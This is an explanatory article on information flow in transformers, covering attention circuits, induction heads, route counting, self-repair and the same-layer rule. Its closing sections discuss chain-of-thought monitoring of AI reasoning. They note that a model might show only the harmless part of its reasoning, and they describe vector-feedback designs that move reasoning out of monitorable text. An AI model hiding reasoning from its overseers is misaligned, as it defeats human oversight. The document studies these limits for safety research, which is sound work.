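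q(i) · k(j) = x(i)ᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x(j)

The head's output, meanwhile, is a weighted sum of terms of the form

(W_O W_V) x(j)

Elhage and colleagues call the first product the query-key circuit and the other the output-value circuit. The query-key circuit takes two residual streams, the reader's and the source's, and returns one number that determines how much the reader receives. The output-value circuit takes only the source's stream and returns the vector to move. Neither a query nor a key means much on its own. If you doubled every query in a head and halved every key, the scores and the model's behavior would stay the same.

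An example from their work shows both circuits. Tokenizers often store a word together with the space before it, so " Ralph" is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph may split into "R" and "alph". In models with one layer and no MLPs, some heads partly specialize in this case. These heads' query-key circuits give a high attention score when the reader is "R" and the source is " Ralph". Their output-value circuits then use " Ralph" to raise the score for "alph" as the next token.

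This separation causes what Elhage and colleagues describe as a kind of bug. Suppose that one head in such a model has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key circuit lets both "in" and "at" read from "keep". The output-value circuit then makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whichever token is reading, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head can change how much of a value the reading token gets, but it can't adapt the value to that token. A larger model can presumably correct much of this error with other heads and MLPs.

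Elhage and colleagues also imagine running a model without MLPs once, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with the weights fixed at those values. Apart from normalization, the scores for the next token in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The nonlinear part of attention is determining where to read. Once that is fixed, moving the information takes only matrix multiplication and addition. Explaining why a head attends to a particular position is harder, and a 2025 article on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, presented a method for tracing this.

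### Janus's account beside the formulas

Janus's post on the two information highways describes each of the three vectors as the answer to a question that a position settles from its current state. In shortened form:

| Vector | Formula | Question, after Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Query | q(i) = W_Q x(i) | Where in the past should this position look? |
| Key | k(j) = W_K x(j) | Which later positions should look here? |
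| Value | v(j) = W_V x(j) | What should those positions receive? |

Training adjusts keys according to how well the model predicts later tokens, so a key can reflect what is likely to be useful at later positions. Explanations of attention often miss this and present a key as a label for what a token contains.

Still, a key can't guarantee that any later position will read it. The model computes the key before the later queries exist, and the hundred extra tokens in the Fido example show how much the attention weight also depends on the other keys. A later position receives only a share of the value, mixed with shares of other values and passed through W_O, which Janus's outline leaves out.

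A standard layer adds the attention result to the residual stream and then adds the MLP's output, as the equations in Ferrando and colleagues show. The outline also mistakenly omits the first addition. It sends the attention result and the incoming residual stream into the MLP, then adds only the MLP's output to the stream.

Because the layer adds the attention output to the residual stream separately from the MLP output, the vector a head fetches stays in the stream, where heads in any later layer can read it directly. If the layer made only one addition, after the MLP, that vector would be lost at the end of the layer unless the MLP happened to reproduce it. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied had no MLPs, and their heads still worked together.

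### Two heads that continue a repeated pattern

The best-known example of this cooperation is the induction head. When a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues first described these heads in two-layer models without MLPs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that they are ordinary attention heads that acquire this behavior in training.

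Suppose a text begins "Mr Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "Mr" at position 1, "Durs" at position 2 and "ley" at position 3, and "Durs" appears again at position 40. To predict at position 40 that "ley" comes next, the model needs to find position 3. This is difficult because the tokens at positions 3 and 40 have nothing in common. The token that matches position 40 is the first "Durs", which is one position before the "ley" that the model needs to find.

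A head in layer 1, called a previous-token head, solves this problem in advance. At every position, it reads mainly from the position just before. At position 3, it reads "Durs" and adds a vector p to the stream to record that the previous token was "Durs". The stream at position 3 now holds the embedding of "ley" plus p.

The induction head is in layer 2. Leaving out the rescaling, its key at position 3 is

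k(3) = W_K (x_ley + p) = W_K x_ley + W_K p

where x_ley is the embedding of "ley". The term W_K p is the previous-token head's output, now part of another head's key. At position 40 the induction head's query represents "Durs", and its query-key circuit has learned to give a high score when the query's token matches the token recorded in p. Position 3 therefore gets most of the weight.

The value at position 3 comes from the same residual stream as the key. The key represents the preceding token, but W_V reads mainly the part of the stream that represents "ley", the token at position 3 itself. The output matrix then writes a vector at position 40 that raises the score of "ley". The key and value were both complete as soon as the model had processed position 3, long before the second "Durs" arrived.

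This algorithm needs more than one layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* explains that B and the second A share no information at the start, so an earlier step has to connect them. If there is no earlier match, the head attends to a special start token, one of the resting places mentioned above.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output becomes part of another's key. A head's output can also become part of another's query (Q-composition) or value (V-composition). *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes an induction mechanism based on Q-composition. In the Dursley example, a layer 1 head at position 40 would find the earlier "Durs" and copy its position, 2. A layer 2 head would use that position in its query and match it to the key at the next position, 3. But this requires the residual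 stream to contain positions that a head can copy. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotary attention doesn't put them there, so the previous-token route is the natural one for most current models.

The evidence for induction heads is unusually good. Elhage and colleagues gave their model sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the causal role of these heads in larger models by setting the output of every induction head to zero while the models predicted artificial sequences with repeated patterns. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed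 above chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the follow-up to the framework paper, argues more broadly that induction heads play a major part in large models' general ability to learn from examples in a prompt, even when nothing repeats word for word. This is much harder to show than that a head copies repeated tokens, and the experiments with random and artificial sequences mainly support the narrower claim about copying.

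### How much context does a value need?

In the induction head, the key contains the context, in this case the previous token, and the value only has to identify the token at its own position. In Beckmann and Butlin's Michael Jordan example, the values have to carry more than the token's identity, because the fact that he plays basketball can't come from the token "Jordan" alone.

Elhage and colleagues tried to measure how much V-composition, in which one head moves what another has already moved, contributed in their two-layer model. They ran the model repeatedly with fixed attention weights to remove this effect, and found that it was fairly small. They suspected it might matter more in larger models, which have many more possible combinations of heads.

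In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models in which some layers computed values from each token's embedding alone, without context. The queries and keys still came from the full residual stream. In those layers, "bank" would have the same value in a text about rivers as in a text about money.

Their smaller model had 12 layers and 135 million parameters. They measured its loss on unseen text in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. With standard values, the loss was 0.854. When the last four layers computed their values from the bare embedding, each with its own W_V and a learned scaling factor, the loss fell to 0.845. The scaling factor alone doesn't explain the gain, because applying one to the standard values gave a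 loss of 0.858. Putting the contextual values back alongside the context-free ones left the loss at 0.845.

He and colleagues also tried having later layers reuse the values from the first layer, which contain no context either. The choice of layers made a large difference. Reusing the values in only the last four layers gave a loss of 0.849, slightly better than the standard model, while reusing them in all 12 layers gave 0.872, which was clearly worse.

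They then replaced the calculation with a lookup table, which they call Bank of Values. Each layer in the last third of the model has its own table, with one learned value vector for every token in the vocabulary. They tested it in a 24-layer model with 780 million parameters. The results below are for equal training computation. The benchmark score is an average over 21 tests, adjusted so that guessing scores zero.

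| Values in the 780M model | Loss (lower is better) | Benchmark score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.722 | 0.260 |
| Computed from the embedding, last third of layers | 0.719 | 0.259 |
| Bank of Values, last third of layers | 0.714 | 0.272 |
| First-layer values reused in every layer | 0.741 | 0.210 |

After a longer training run of 100 billion tokens per model, Bank of Values still had a lower loss (0.663 against 0.671) and a higher benchmark score (0.351 against 0.334). It did better on 16 of the 21 tests.

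Some of this gain has nothing to do with context. Values computed from the embedding are as context-free as values from the table, but only the table improved the benchmark score. He and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the table needs less computation per token, which lets the model train on more text for the same total computation. The extra storage may well help too. Eight tables, each with 1,536 numbers for each of 32,768 tokens, hold about 400 million learned numbers, while the value matrices they replace hold about 19 million. The safer conclusion is that removing context from the late values did no measurable harm on average, since values computed from the embedding were about as good as standard ones at this size.

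Even in these models, context affects what a late layer moves. The keys depend on the full residual stream, so the surrounding text can determine whether a later position reads "bank". But the late layers can't move a conclusion the model reached at "bank". In the 780M model, a fact like "plays basketball" would have to move to its destination within the first 16 layers, where values still carry context. With context-free values in every layer, the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 0.396 to 0.230, which suggests that this early movement is important.

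Existing large models may still send useful context through their late values. He and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so each could learn to move its contextual information before the restricted layers began. A model trained with standard values didn't have to do this, so its later layers may depend on contextual values that it could have learned to do without. To find out, someone would have to replace the late values in the finished model and measure how much worse it performs.

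Another limit, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested no model above 780 million parameters. They also don't know why only the deeper layers can do without context. An average over mostly short tests could hide a drop in performance on tasks where a model computes an intermediate result in a late layer and needs it at another position. A much larger model might use the values in its late layers to move such results between positions.

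## How many routes lead from one token and layer to another?

A result computed at one position can reach a later position in more than one way. The later position can read it directly, or a position in between can copy it first and the later position can read that copy in a higher layer. Information never moves left or down. In each layer, it can stay at its position or move right any number of positions in a single attention read, and then it moves up one layer.

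Information that moves zero positions stays in its own column, either because the residual stream carries it past the attention step or because a head reads from the same position it writes to.

Janus's post gives a small example in which information moves one layer up and two positions right. In "Fido is a dog", that means moving from "Fido" at the input to layer 1 to "a" just after the attention step of layer 2. This takes two reads, one per layer, and there are three possible routes.

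| Route | Read in layer 1 | Read in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then right | Stays at "Fido" | "a" reads from "Fido" |
| Through the middle | "is" reads from "Fido" | "a" reads from "is" |
| Right, then up | "a" reads from "Fido" | Stays at "a" |

In the middle route, the information moves up a layer at "is". (An online copy of the post misprints this position as the starting one.)

For a longer trip of n layers up and m positions right, there are n + 1 reads, because one comes before the first upward move and one after the last. The distances covered by these reads have to add up to m. To count the possibilities, write m dots in a row and insert n bars. The dots before the first bar are the distance covered by the first read, the dots between the first and second bars are the distance covered by the second, and so on. Each route corresponds to one arrangement of m + n symbols, and choosing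 which n of them are bars determines the arrangement. The number of routes is therefore

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

With m = 2 and n = 1, this gives 3, as in the table. For a destination 80 layers up and 1,000 positions to the right, it gives about 3.3 × 10^122. Janus notes that the count soon exceeds the number of atoms in the visible universe, usually estimated at about 10^80. With 80 layers, it does so at a distance of fewer than 300 tokens.

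Jin, Dong and Li (2026) use the same formula in *RIFT* but count reads instead of upward moves. A whole 80-layer model has 80 reads and only 79 upward moves between them, so the count for 1,000 positions is lower, about 2.4 × 10^121. They also point out that the count varies widely between tokens. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the last one has 28 routes to the final output, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10^27. The last token has only one, as *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) notes.

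The formula leaves out some choices. In a model of GPT-3's size, any of 96 heads can move the information to the right. A move of zero has 97 options, the 96 heads and the bypass. Between the two reads in the Fido example, the information can also go through the MLP or skip it. With these choices included, the example has 55,680 routes instead of three.

### A model as a sum of paths

In a model without MLPs, each route makes its own contribution to the output, and these contributions add up exactly. Elhage and colleagues showed this with what they call path expansion. Once the attention weights are fixed, and leaving normalization aside, each layer applies the bypass plus its heads to the incoming vectors. Multiplying out two such layers works like ordinary algebra:

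(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

Here a is a head in layer 1 and b is a head in layer 2. The 1 on the right is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, a and b are paths through one head, and ab is the path through both. Elhage and colleagues call ab a "virtual attention head" because it has its own attention pattern and output-value matrix, each the product of the corresponding matrices of the two heads. For example, two previous-token heads in succession form a virtual head that reads from two tokens back. The researchers often saw previous-token heads but no heads that read from two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already do this.

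The number of virtual heads grows quickly with depth. A model of GPT-3's size has 9,216 ordinary heads, about 42 million possible pairs of heads in different layers, and about 126 billion triples.

To measure how much the longer paths matter, Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model several times with the same attention weights. In one run, they kept every head's output out of the residual stream, so only the direct path affected the prediction. In the next, they inserted the outputs the heads had produced from the bare embeddings, which added the paths through one head. The following run added the paths through two heads. Adding these two-head paths made little difference, which is the small V-composition effect mentioned earlier.

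Path expansion doesn't carry over to ordinary transformers, because the MLP neurons are nonlinear. If two routes reach the same neuron, its output generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each route alone. You can still count the routes, but the model's output no longer splits exactly into one contribution per route.

### Giving the routes weights

Counting routes doesn't distinguish strong ones from negligible ones. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, made an early attempt to do so using only the attention weights. They averaged the weights over all the heads in a layer, then gave half the total weight to this average and half to the token's own position, to represent the residual stream. Each possible move in a layer then has a weight between 0 and 1.

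They combined these weights in two ways. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. It then calculates the largest total flow that the network can carry.

Suppose that in both layers "a" has the attention weights from the earlier example (0.665 on "Fido", 0.090 on "is" and 0.245 on itself), and that "is" has weights of 0.5 on "Fido" and 0.5 on itself.

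| Route from "Fido" to "a" | Weights of the two moves | Product (rollout) | Narrowest pipe (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then right | 1 and 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Through the middle | 0.250 and 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Right, then up | 0.333 and 0.622 | 0.207 | 0.333 |
| Total | | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The flow total is a simple sum here because no two routes share a pipe. In a deeper model, routes share many pipes, and Abnar and Zuidema point out that adding up the routes would then exceed the shared pipes' capacity. The model's own vectors impose a similar limit. All the routes from "Fido" to "a" start from the same d numbers and end in one vector of d numbers. More routes can deliver more copies or different mixtures of that information, but they don't increase the capacity at either end.

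Rollout also shows that most routes must be very weak. The weights of all the routes that end at a given vector, from every starting token, add up to 1. So of the 10^122 routes between two distant tokens, at most 1,000 can have a weight of 0.001 or more.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. In the top layer, the attention weights alone had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. By that depth, the vector at each position contains information from many tokens, so a high weight on a position doesn't identify the token whose information the head is moving.

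Attention weights are also misleading in ways that rollout doesn't correct. They don't reflect the length of the value vectors or what the output-value matrices do to them. They also don't show information that acts through a key or query. In the Dursley example, the induction head's weights don't show that the head depends on the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads as an example of how attention patterns can be informative and misleading at the same time.

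### A few strong routes

The verb model had no causal mask, so every token could read from every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder-only model, rollout and attention flow would both favor the earliest tokens. Jin and colleagues tested this on four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They replaced single tokens in 576 prompts with random tokens of the same kind and measured the effect on the model's answer. On 383 of the 384 prompts given to the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of the text. Rollout also mostly reflected position. Early tokens have far more routes to the output, and adding up all the weak routes hides the few that matter.

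The paper's own method, RIFT, scores a token by its single best route. It adds up 1/weight for each move, so one low-weight move makes a route's total very high, and picks the route with the lowest total. In the Fido example, "up, then right" has a total of 1 + 3 = 4, while the route through "is" has a total of 4 + 22 = 26. RIFT's scores had an average rank correlation between 0.52 and 0.68 with the measured effects, depending on the model and task. Rollout, flow and simple distance never got above 0.37.

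In every test, the best route from the token that contained the answer moved right only once in at least 94 percent of prompts. On these routes, the information stayed in its own column until a single read moved it to the final position, where it stayed. Only 81 of the 3.3 × 10^122 routes in the large example move right just once, while a typical route moves right in about 75 of its 81 reads.

This result needs some caution because RIFT is biased towards routes with few moves. It gives each move to the right a penalty of at least 2, and staying in the same column a penalty between 1 and 2. The prompts were also short, at most 307 tokens, and most required the model to look up a single letter. A task that combines intermediate results from several positions presumably needs longer routes. Jin and colleagues also did not test, by blocking the routes they identified, whether the models depended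 on them.

Research on older residual networks found a similar gap between the number of paths and their importance. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) explains that a network with n residual blocks has 2^n paths, because each block can be used or skipped, and that the path lengths follow a binomial distribution. The most common paths therefore use about half the blocks, which makes them about 55 layers deep in a 110-layer network. But Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found that most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

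### Do the routes back each other up?

Janus infers from the number of routes that the transformations along the way are "probably not very destructive", that the redundancy probably helps the model reconstruct earlier states, and that the overlapping routes create interference patterns that encode subtle differences between those states. The last idea is speculation. Contributions that arrive by different routes add as vectors, so they can reinforce or cancel each other, but that doesn't show that the model uses the resulting pattern. To show that it does, researchers would have to change what arrives by one of two routes, keep the other fixed, and find a later part of the model that responds specifically to the difference.

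*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of how destructive layers are by comparing what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the additions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean perpendicular and −1 exactly opposite). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. The correction removes some directions almost completely and reinforces others. Anything it removes is available to only one later layer, so most of the routes in the count are closed to that information.

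Most of the evidence on redundancy comes from experiments that disable part of a model and check whether other parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output from unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer and made up for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Possibly 30 percent of it came from the final normalization, which can compensate without a second route. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalization amplifies what remains.

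Other parts of the model can appear to compensate for a removed head even when the information had no second route. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the correct answer's score, and a later part always subtracts a third of what the head added, leaving 2. Without the head, the later part has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The model seems to have made up for a third of the loss, but no other part has supplied the answer.

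Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair is. In four models judging whether statements were true, they weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss should respond suddenly at some point. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal even in the undamaged model. They chose the units for their connection to words for true and false, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

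In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of compensation on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to retrieve the right name. When they disabled ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the other parts made up for 0.97 points of the lost score. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. The remaining heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 by contributing more on balance, and normalization supplied the rest. So there is probably some real backup, although the 0.51 may include opposing parts that the researchers didn't identify.

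The compensation was much weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where, without compensation, each would have lost 0.5 points from the disabled heads. The model with 410 million parameters made up for the entire loss. The model with 12 billion parameters still lost 0.38 points, even though it has more layers and therefore far more possible routes.

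## Why can a token not use the finished work of earlier tokens straight away?

Information can take many routes from one token to a later one, but none leads from a higher layer to a lower one. Layer 5 at a later position can read only the keys and values that layer 5 produced at earlier positions, and layer 5 produced those from the output of layer 4. Suppose an 80-layer model has finished with "Fido" and is now working on "is". The output of layer 60 at "Fido" already exists, but the first layer at "is" that can use it is layer 61, so only the last 20 layers can make use of it. No later position can read the output of layer 80, because there is no layer 81 to turn it into keys and values.

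*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls intermediate results, such as those from layer 60, "depth-frozen" because the cache keeps them but only higher layers can read them.

### One trip through the memory blocks

The memory-block program in nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers* shows where this restriction comes from. For each word, the program goes through these steps:

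1. Calculate something from the word and its position.
2. Write the result to this position's cell in block 1.
3. Read block 1, from the first cell up to this one.
4. Calculate something from the word and the data just read.
5. Write to block 2, read block 2, and continue in this way to the last block.
6. Output a prediction for the next word.

In "Fido is a dog", the word "a" is at position 3. At step 2 the program hasn't read any cells yet, so it can only write something about "a" by itself. At step 3 it reads the cells for "Fido" and "is", but the cell for "is" describes only that word, because the program also filled it at step 2. The cells in block 2 are the first that can hold anything about how the words relate, such as the fact that "is" follows a name.

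The same trade-off applies at every block: later blocks can hold more refined results, but less of the program remains to work on them. For example, results at a block four-fifths of the way through can take up to four-fifths of the program to compute, leaving only a fifth to use them.

During generation, every block already has a finished cell for "Fido" by the time the program starts on "is", yet step 3 still reads only block 1. The rule exists because of training, where the whole text is available in advance. The software can then run the program for every position at once: step 1 everywhere, then all the writes to block 1, then all the reads, and so on. Each read needs only what the other copies of the program have just written. If step 3 read the last block instead, the software would have to finish "Fido" before it could run step 3 for "is", and finish "is" before it could run step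 3 for "a".

For a 96-layer model and a training text of 2,000 tokens, the rule means computing 96 layers in sequence instead of 192,000. The total amount of arithmetic is about the same, but the chips used for training are very good at doing many calculations at once. nostalgebraist estimates that this accounts for most or even all of transformers' advantage over older recurrent networks, which had to work through a text token by token. A transformer computes the same results whether it processes tokens in parallel or one at a time, so what it learns in training still works when it generates text.

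The rule also speeds up the reading of a prompt, because the software processes the prompt's tokens in parallel too. Wang and colleagues remark that the rule has no benefit during generation, since the tokens come one after another anyway, but that is true only of the tokens the model writes.

### Two-step questions

The rule should do the most harm when one result depends on another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon in layer 27 at "Imagine", the final "is" can read this only from layer 28 upwards. If the weights that store the fact about Lennon's wife are in layer 15, the final "is" has already passed through them before it can read Lennon's name.

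In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this on six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 such questions from the database Wikidata. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", because a correct answer to those might come from a lucky association. They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

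To find out where the model resolved each step, the researchers copied a vector from the question into a second prompt that led the model to describe whatever the vector represented. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the intermediate answer ("Lennon") first appeared at "Imagine" around layer 27 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last position around layer 31. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the averages were about 8 and 17. When the researchers blocked attention between the two positions and looked for traces of the intermediate answer at the last position, they found that the information crossed mostly in the middle layers. The method detected the intermediate answer at "Imagine" in only 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the averages cover only those cases.

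Biran and colleagues suspected that the failures happened because the first step came too late. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared around layer 12 in questions the model failed and around layer 9 in those it got right. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

In their other, more direct test, they reran each failed question but replaced the vector at an early layer with one that a later layer had produced at the same position in the first run. This sent the later layer's result back through the lower layers, and it fixed 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

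These figures are generous, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. An 80-layer model has more than 3,000 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck. Still, the experiment shows that the model often had what it needed for the second step, but in layers that the intermediate result had already passed. Biran and colleagues did not propose the method for practical use, and thought letting the model write out its reasoning would work far better.

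*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the closed route during training, so the best layers don't have to be picked separately for each question. It trained models that added the output of one block of layers to the input at the next token, and compared different source blocks. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in another, and the shallowest blocks were clearly worse. Lower layers can evidently use results from much higher up. The last block may have done less well because its output is specialized for predicting the next token, and the next position receives that token anyway. Its disadvantage was small, about 0.004 nats of prediction loss, and each setting had only one training run.

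### The sampled token is the way back down

In a standard transformer, the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom is through the sampled token, which enters layer 1 at the next position. If the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the tokens of his name can then pass through every layer, including any that store facts about his marriage.

This route carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, and it carries that much only if every token is equally likely, which almost never happens in real text.

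The token doesn't have to carry everything, however. Later positions can still read the keys and values behind it at the layers where they were computed, so the token only needs to supply what the lower layers lack. It can also be useful without adding any information in the strict sense. If the software always picks the most likely token, the text so far completely determines the next one, but writing it down still gives the lower layers a result they could not have computed themselves.

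This is how a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, gives the model more sequential steps. In an 80-layer model, a single token gets 80 layers of processing. Over 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each of which can depend on the one before, the model can apply up to 80,000 layers in sequence.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutes, describes this as an opportunity for oversight. The paper argues that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point, so another system could read the text and flag signs of planned misbehavior. Models also often write out reasoning that they could have done silently, but the paper considers this habit less reliable because further training could remove it.

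Korbak and colleagues' claim that long reasoning needs the text follows from the architecture. Whether people can understand this text depends on training, because models first learn to use words by predicting human writing, but later training could give those words other meanings. Korbak and colleagues also conceded that a text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all.

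### How much reasoning can stay unwritten?

What counts as "sufficiently long" depends on how much a model can compute between two tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that does not pass through a step people can interpret, such as a written token.

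Counting layers would be ambiguous, because different designs put different amounts of work into a layer. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, instead break the network down into operations on at most two numbers. To add four numbers, for example, you can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums, which makes two steps in sequence. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the total comes to

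11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, this gives 11,662. The length of the text hardly matters, because attention reads all earlier positions in parallel. The figure is an upper bound, since someone might find a shallower way to do the same computation.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for any standard transformer with L layers, hidden dimension d and a text of S tokens:

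depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Both logarithms are rounded up. For GPT-3's sizes and 2,048 tokens, the depth is 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Doubling the hidden dimension would raise it by less than 5 percent, while doubling the number of layers would double it. According to the team, mostly from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly. Developers have lengthened models' reasoning mainly by having them write more.

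The results are very different for other architectures. The table applies the scaling rules from both papers to a model with 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, counting only layers and steps between tokens.

| Architecture | Where an unwritten chain can go | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up, with jumps to the right | 80 |
| Transformer that runs its layers twice per token | Up twice, with jumps to the right | 160 |
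| Recurrent network | Up, or right one token at a time | 1,080 |
| Transformer that feeds back vectors instead of tokens | Up, right and back down | 80,000 |

Opaque depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Google's DiffusionGemma revises many tokens at once over a series of steps and also passes vectors from step to step. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if nobody can interpret what passes between the steps, but only 1.1 times if people can.

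Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases in advance with a rule about training. Roughly, a token counts as interpretable if the model first learned it from human-understandable data and developers have not since turned it into a code for something else. Text that becomes garbled during later training still counts as interpretable. A low score therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to read that reasoning.

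### Designs that open the route

Researchers have tried for years to give lower layers access to the finished work of earlier tokens. The Feedback Transformer, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by combining the outputs of all layers at each position into one vector that every layer at later positions can read. But training then has to go through the text one token at a time, which the same-layer rule avoids.

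Coconut, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input without sampling a token. The model can take many such steps, called continuous thoughts, before it writes anything. Each thought depends on the one before, so they can't all run in parallel in the usual way. They also leave no text for a monitor to read, and a thousand of them make the opaque depth a thousand times that of a single pass.

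Wang and colleagues keep the sampled token but send the last layer's vector along with it. In their full-bandwidth transformer, the input at position j is

u(j) = W_H x(L, j − 1) ⊙ σ(W_G e(j))

Here e(j) is the embedding of the token, W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the token determines how much of each entry in the transformed vector is kept.

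Exact training would again have to process one token at a time, so the team approximates it. The model first processes the whole text in parallel as usual. The software then shifts the final vectors one position to the right, combines them with the tokens, and runs the model again. Each extra pass carries the feedback one token further.

To save computation, the team adds these passes only in the last quarter of training. With at most two passes, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. Using three passes in 3 percent of the batches solved this, although the researchers do not know exactly why so few passes are enough. In total, training takes 1.28 or 1.5 times the usual computation, depending on the version. Generating each token takes less than 1 percent more computation.

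A full-bandwidth model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens and then instruction-tuned, solved 67.9 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. A standard model trained on the same amount of text solved 62.9 percent, and one trained on twice as much solved 68.4 percent. With feedback switched off, the full-bandwidth model fell to 64.5 percent, so most of its advantage over the standard model came from using the feedback. The team has not tested larger models.

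Wang and colleagues point out that their design leaves the longest chain of computation during generation unchanged, because a standard model can already pass a token from the top to the bottom at every step. In their design, a whole vector travels along that chain. This matters a great deal for oversight, because long reasoning no longer has to pass through the token. Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning when it used the feedback, as you would expect if some of the work had moved into the vectors. The researchers acknowledge that their design makes monitoring harder.

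Attention Latent Feedback, the full design from Xiong and colleagues, lets every attention or MLP step read a weighted mixture of the previous token's outputs from the same depth and above. It uses two parallel passes in the last quarter of training, which adds roughly a quarter to the training computation. It also adds about 1.1 percent to the computation per generated token. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on 17 tests rose from 45.1 to 47.0 percent.

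Across the three model sizes, the loss on unseen text fell by 0.022 to 0.024 nats, or about 2 percent lower perplexity. So in models of this size, the same-layer rule probably doesn't hurt performance much on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues saw a larger gain on math problems, which suggests that the rule hurts performance more when a task has several dependent steps, but the two designs and test conditions are too different for a close comparison.

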